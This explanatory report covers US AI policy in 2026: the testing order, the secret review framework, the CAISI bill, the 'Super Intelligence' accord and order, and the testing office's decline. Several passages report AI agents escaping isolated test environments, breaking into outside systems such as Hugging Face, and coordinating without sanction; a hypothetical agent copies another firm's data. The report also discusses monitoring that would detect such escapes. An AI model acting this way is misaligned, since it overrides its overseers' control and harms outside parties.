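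Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Biden's 2023 reporting requirement had gone further.

| | Reporting duty, October 2023 | Testing framework, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" | "promote AI innovation and security" |
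| Legal force | compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | voluntary, with an express denial of licensing power |
| Risks covered | weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | advanced cyber capabilities |
| Publicity | public threshold of 10^26 operations; reports went to the government | classified threshold; no duty to publish the framework |

Trump's version is stronger in one respect. Under the 2026 order, government testers can examine the model themselves if the company agrees, while Biden's officials would have received a company's account of its own tests.

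The law firm Arnold & Porter called the order a "notable departure" from the administration's deregulatory approach in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans", Lennett reported, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought its "voluntarism" was a fiction. The text alone favors Sanders's view, because a developer that ignores the order breaks no rule. Thierer's view depends on how officials use their other powers, one of which they used within days.

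### How voluntary it was

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June and had taken it offline by Friday. According to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), it did so because the Commerce Department had sent it a private letter restricting foreign access to the model. The apparent cause was a jailbreak. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that the letter also forced a second model, Mythos 5, offline. It also reports that OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models later that month to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved them one by one.

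Neither step contradicts the order. Trump had denied only that section 3 created a licensing power, and the letter to Anthropic relied on export-control law, which long predates the order. But the companies learned that Washington could take a model off the market within days, without first publishing a standard. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a company could not realistically refuse once the White House decided its model was a national security risk.

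The Sacks camp had therefore been right to worry about compulsion, but the compulsion came through a different law from the one they were watching. Permanently cancelling the order would not have prevented it. A published testing process might even have helped Anthropic by giving it a standard to meet or a decision to dispute.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before an August meeting with AI companies to ask what standards it used to evaluate models and what had justified the restrictions on Anthropic. They objected to "unpredictable" governance (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*).

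### A bill for CAISI

On 18 June Representative Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would give CAISI a more settled status by writing it into law. The bill is separate from the FRONTIER Act, and its sponsors include Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June.

The bill would amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the statute in which Congress had first adopted the phrase "trustworthy artificial intelligence". It would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials and replaces "standards" with "security". A future president could not abolish or rename a statutory office by order. That protection was worth having, because by November the administration had renamed the office again, to CAISSI, and asked its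 staff to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Funding was harder to settle. Congress had given the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, and the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reported. Congress would still have to provide that money in a separate spending law. Obernolte thought his own figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

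The vote shows that members of both parties would support a testing office with "security" and "innovation" in its title, but it is weaker evidence that they would fund one. The office has agreements with five of the richest companies in the world, yet a budget of $20 million a year would be less than the cost of training some of the models it examines.

### The framework that nobody published

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the text with invited companies, including those three as well as Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Yicai reported that some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting,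 so the framework may not have been complete.

What outsiders know of the contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, mostly through Axios:

- A covered model is closed (its developer does not let others download it), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- Open models are outside the framework, which also says that nothing in it restricts them after release.
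- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

"National security risks" sounds broader than the cyber capabilities in the order, but without a definition, readers cannot tell whether the officials meant to widen the scope.

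One practical argument for exempting open models is that Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones and are unlikely to offer them to the NSA first, so a rule that covered them would in effect have slowed only American developers. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also linked the exemption to price. But the exemption is hard to defend as a safety measure. A developer can withdraw or repair a closed model after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but cannot recall an open one that thousands of people have downloaded, so early testing is most useful for the models that the framework leaves out.

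The limits on employees deserve more attention than they received. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that many proposals for governing AI overlook a company's own use of an unreleased model. But officials also asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's internal tests, and OpenAI had traced their unsanctioned coordination to early May. A review in the last month before launch could easily come too late to catch such behaviour.

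### The reasons for secrecy and the objections

Trump had ordered officials to classify the cyber benchmark but not the framework. The White House official told Axios that the government would not necessarily share a document with the public just because it was unclassified, which does little to explain why the framework was withheld. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* includes no explanation from the White House. Officials had told the companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

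Semafor's *View* column made a better case for secrecy than the government did. It argued that the science was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, and that the real purpose of testing was to give the government an early look at what was coming. That knowledge could help with both defence and attack, so it was worth keeping quiet. This is a fair reason to hide the test questions and results, but a weaker reason not to tell a company whether its model is covered.

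Smaller developers complained about this. Semafor reported that firms that had not been at the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew nothing about. Companies that publish open models were unsure whether they could submit them. Nolan found that some feared customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", so an exemption meant to spare them could reduce their sales. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text. Vance had warned in Paris that safety rules could protect dominant companies, but his administration had shown its rules only to a group made up mainly of such companies.

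Both supporters and opponents of stricter regulation objected, for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know its contents. Thierer, who wants fewer rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's. Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, wanted a civilian agency to do the work so that people could see and question it.

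Londoño (2026) made the criticism most relevant to the framing in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He argued that outside evaluations exist to let people who did not build a model rely on it. A hospital buying an AI system wants to know that someone competent has checked the developer's claims. Even a good test gives the hospital no reassurance if nobody outside the process knows who the testers are, what they looked for or what they found. A favourable result might also look like a reward for political friends. He thought the government could publish its definitions and criteria while keeping dangerous technical details secret.

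His argument shows a difference between trust and security that officials had tended to blur since 2023. A test can improve security in private, because a patched flaw is harmless whether or not anyone hears about it, but it can build trust only if people know about it. Trump had kept the testing, but the secrecy removed most of the benefit that earlier governments had promised from it. The House Science Committee's bill could have restored some of that benefit by giving a civilian office a permanent role, but it would not have required the White House to publish this framework.

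CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished as of 10 September. Neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even say that one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its new model, Astra, and that the process had been "productive".

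## September to December 2026: the voluntary accord and the term "Super Intelligence"

The government's unpublished testing framework covered a model's last weeks before release, but the agents that caused the most alarm in the summer of 2026 were running in the companies' own tests. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped isolated environments and got into outside systems, and Anthropic later reported several similar cases, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and he and Sam Altman of OpenAI pressed for government guardrails. Trump refused to slow down, arguing that the United States had to keep its lead over China.

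On 29 September, Trump hosted a White House lunch for nearly two dozen technology leaders. The same day he posted a one-page agreement, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", on Truth Social. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, six company leaders signed it with him: Elon Musk (xAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google), Amodei (Anthropic) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, rather than Altman.

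Five of those six companies, all but xAI, had also joined Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023. Nvidia joined with the second group that September, as Saenz reported in *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and two Palantir executives were also at the White House but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although all three companies had signed in 2023. Their reasons are not on record. Microsoft had agreed in May to let the government test its models, so avoiding scrutiny was probably not its reason. Zuckerberg said that the leaders of "every major American lab" had taken part, which is true only if Microsoft and Amazon are not counted as major labs.

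### Four layers

The signatories began by accepting that every company should develop its technology "safely and in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". They then promised four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". (Alignment is how far a model pursues the goals its developers meant it to have.)
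2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord's first layer is broader than anything the Trump administration had previously asked of developers. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the government's testers to look for "demonstrable" risks and did not mention loss of control, and the June 2026 testing order was about hacking skill. The accord covers a model that breaks into a system on its own, and it applies during training, before the June framework would have covered the model. The administration presumably came to see this risk as demonstrable after the summer's incidents.

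The accord's design resembles the way listed companies supervise their accounts, with internal checks, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. But the law requires a financial audit, and the auditor compares the books with published accounting rules. The accord's auditors have no such rules yet. They are to judge whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do.

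Suppose that Larkfield, the imaginary developer whose agent escaped from a test and copied another firm's data, had signed the accord. It would have promised to prevent this kind of break-in. If its monitoring plan was to read the agents' network logs once a day, and its staff did so, the auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring operated as intended, even though the agent had gone unchecked for several hours. A good auditor would add that the plan was poor, but only Larkfield's board committee would have to read the report.

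The signatories also promised to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The wording is notable because Trump's officials had removed "safety" from the names of a testing office and a research consortium.

The companies take a legal risk by meeting to write standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted that plaintiffs had already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026)). Competitors who agree to release products more slowly may be breaking the law, even if their motives are good. Following a rule made by Congress carries much less of this risk, so companies that want a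 slower pace have a practical reason to prefer legislation.

### The accord beside the 2023 commitments

The companies made eight promises to Biden in 2023. The table sets each one against the nearest promise in the accord.

| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | attack models on purpose to find flaws, with attention to weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias | monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop unintended hacking |
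| Sharing information | work towards sharing knowledge of risks with other companies and governments | meet to write standards |
| Theft | protect unreleased model weights | no matching promise |
| Outsiders who find flaws | reward them for reporting | no matching promise |
| AI-generated audio and images | mark them | no matching promise |
| Reports on new models | publish what each can and cannot do | send reports on controls to a board committee |
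| Bias and privacy | prioritise research | no matching promise |
| Uses for the public good | build AI for problems such as cancer | no matching promise |
| Checks on the company itself | no matching promise | internal team, outside auditor, board committee |
| Models covered | only those more powerful than any already released | frontier models in training and in use |
| Expected future | keep the promises until similar regulation comes into force | "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time |

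In 2023 the companies mostly promised to take steps with their models or to tell people about them, whereas in 2026 they promised to organise themselves in a certain way. One strength of the accord is that it is not limited to future models. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted that the 2023 commitments were. The accord also makes someone other than the people who built the controls responsible for checking them.

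The accord is weaker on openness than the 2023 promises, under which anyone could see whether a company had published a report on its latest model. Under the accord, an outsider can see that a company has appointed an auditor, but not what the auditor found. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on severe risks, had praised two of the 2023 promises in particular, testing for dangerous capabilities and sharing information about risks between organisations, and called commitments of this kind "essential" (Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*). The accord keeps the testing in another form but reduces the information sharing to a series of meetings about standards.

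It is odd that Trump left theft out of the accord, because JD Vance had promised in Paris to protect American AI from it, and the same point appeared in the June order. Officials probably thought they had dealt with theft elsewhere and wrote the accord quickly in response to the summer's break-ins.

Bias is missing too, which is no surprise after the changes of 2025.

### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". House Speaker Mike Johnson described it more modestly as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) observed that the signatories had set no penalties and had not decided who would choose the auditors or what standards they would apply. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the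 companies were keeping their promises.

Biden's commitments had no remedy either, but his staff had said that binding obligations would follow. The text Trump signed leaves them as a later possibility. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In Paris he had warned politicians to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules. Under the accord, six very large companies agreed to write the standards themselves, and no smaller rival signed.

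Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about the risks, and other Democrats in Congress kept asking for stronger protections. The public seems to have supported this. In a Quinnipiac University poll reported by Bloomberg, 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI.

The signatories repeated the argument about trust that officials had made since 2023, writing that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But the layers do not require anything to be published, so the criticism that Londoño of the Cato Institute had made of the secret testing framework also applies to the accord.

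The accord could still change how companies behave. Once an auditor has warned a board committee in writing that the company's monitoring does not work, the directors have a strong personal reason to act, because the warning could come out in a lawsuit after an accident. That pressure does not depend on the government, but it does depend on the company choosing an auditor who is willing to write the warning.

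Some of the promised work was set to become compulsory for the largest developers. The Illinois audit requirement starts in 2028, and many developers already had internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring noted. The state laws do not obviously require the board committee, though.

### The order on "Super Intelligence"

The accord's title uses "super intelligence" in an unusual sense. Researchers normally use the word for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything, and many of them use it when warning about extinction. Trump meant AI in general, as the Center for AI Safety explained in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

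Trump made the term "Super Intelligence" official on the same day in an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). In the order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, he argues that American scientists named the field of artificial intelligence seventy years ago and that today's systems "far exceed" what they had in mind. He writes that the most advanced systems do much more than imitate human intelligence, and that the government's vocabulary should reflect the "limitless opportunities" they create. The order does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "trust", although he signed it within hours of discussing AI's risks over lunch.

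Hindustan Times gives a different motive, that Trump thought AI had a branding problem. In the Quinnipiac poll, which also found support for guardrails, 73% of people said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The branding motive is compatible with the earlier one, which is the only one Trump put in writing. The new name was less popular in an early poll cited by Crowell & Moring, in which 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

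Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump added that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". The whole instruction applies only as far as the law permits, and it does not require agencies to change existing regulations, contracts, grants, presidential orders or historical documents.

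Trump could not change the statutes, so the law still says "artificial intelligence". For the time being, he gave "Super Intelligence" the definition of the old term in the Act that set up the national AI initiative. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. In federal correspondence, "Super Intelligence" therefore now includes software that shortlists job applicants, as well as the chatbot that Trump told agencies, in a second order that day, to put on the website America.gov to help people find government services.

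Trump's more consequential instruction was for his science and technology adviser to send him draft legislation within 60 days, by 28 November, with a federal definition of Super Intelligence that matches the abilities described in the order. The adviser also had to assess whether the new definition should "modify, expand upon, or otherwise supersede" the existing legal definition of AI, and propose matching changes to other statutes. Trump did not ask him to publish the draft.

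Only Congress can change the term in federal law, and merely swapping the words would have very little effect. But a new definition built around systems that amplify human ingenuity and "unlock new forms of creativity" could leave out a hiring tool, which does neither, and any federal law that relied on the old definition might then stop covering it. A new definition could also make the law vaguer, since it is hard to test in court whether a program has unlocked creativity. Crowell & Moring advised businesses to watch how such a law would affect the scope of the existing definition.

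Federal agencies complied quickly. NIST staff last modified *Super intelligence* (2017), the web page that introduces the agency's AI work, on 30 September, a day after the order. The page now describes the agency's "super intelligence efforts", although the caption data for its main picture still refers to "different areas of AI". The National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, also adopted the term on its own page, NSF's *Super Intelligence*.

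At NASA, the change went beyond headings. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) uses internal documents and meeting recordings to show senior officials pushing staff to speed up changes to the agency's communications and digital systems, and employees worrying about it. The order placed no duty on anyone outside government. The six executives had signed a document with the new term in its title, and Musk also posted "Super Intelligence" on X that day. Zuckerberg praised the accord in a post about "the technology each lab is building", which uses neither term.

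### The Super Intelligence Force

On Sunday 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force* (2026). At the time of the lunch he had been considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. The Force has four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
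- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service

Their job is to coordinate federal policy so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". They have 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. Trump told them to work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and the companies themselves.

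That list is wider than the group of companies that saw the testing framework in August, and its inclusion of religious organisations suggests that Trump was listening to conservatives who distrust the industry. One of the leaders comes from intelligence and one from defence, which suggests a focus on security. Ferguson is the only regulator. He could push the report in either direction, because his commission was among the bodies investigating alleged harms from AI but had also proposed the theory that federal law already overrides some state AI laws.

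None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which employs the government's testers of advanced models. Trump also asked for a separate report on risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. By the end of 2026, the government had commissioned two studies of the dangers of AI, while the office that measured those dangers was in serious trouble.

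### From CAISI to CAISSI

CAISI signed testing agreements with three more developers in May 2026, while it was losing its leaders. The Associated Press described the office's decline on 8 November in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

In April the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has also been its acting director since then. The centre's work depends on companies trusting it with unreleased models, so it needs a director they can easily reach, and someone who also runs NIST is a poor substitute for a full-time director.

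The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The reports had mostly covered Chinese models, but they gave buyers and researchers measurements that no company had paid for. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, although most of the leading developers are American. The $20 million a year in the House Science Committee's bill would still be only about a quarter of the British figure. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding and support. The request may be partly self-interested, because a weak federal tester makes it harder to argue that federal rules should replace state ones, but OpenAI was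 also asking for better-equipped people to examine its own products.

By November officials had given the centre its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The "AI" in the initials now stood for "Advancing Innovation", and "standards" came after "innovation" instead of before it. The word "safety", dropped in 2025, did not return, even though Trump had just signed an accord on the safety of the same companies' systems.

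Another part of NIST had gone through a similar change in May. The AI Safety Consortium, which Biden's officials had set up in 2024, became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The agency said it wanted to encourage innovation, and the change followed a recommendation in the Action Plan. Yet at least two of the six new task groups would have suited the old consortium, one on bias and limitations in generative tools and another on chemical and biological security. A more detailed comparison is hard because NIST never published records of the original group's meetings or results.

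Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there, and no public document confirms the arrangement. Critics feared that political appointees might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such decisions.

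Other people thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. They have a point, since a small office inside a standards agency is easy to ignore, and the White House had given CAISI most of its tasks in 2025. But the request was informal, so the next chief of staff could end the arrangement without any formal process. In the meantime, a tester who found something embarrassing about a favoured company would be telling the White House first.

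The Associated Press compared this with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards that manufacturers must meet. CAISSI can still run tests, but it has now given up publishing the results, and it has never had the power to set binding standards.
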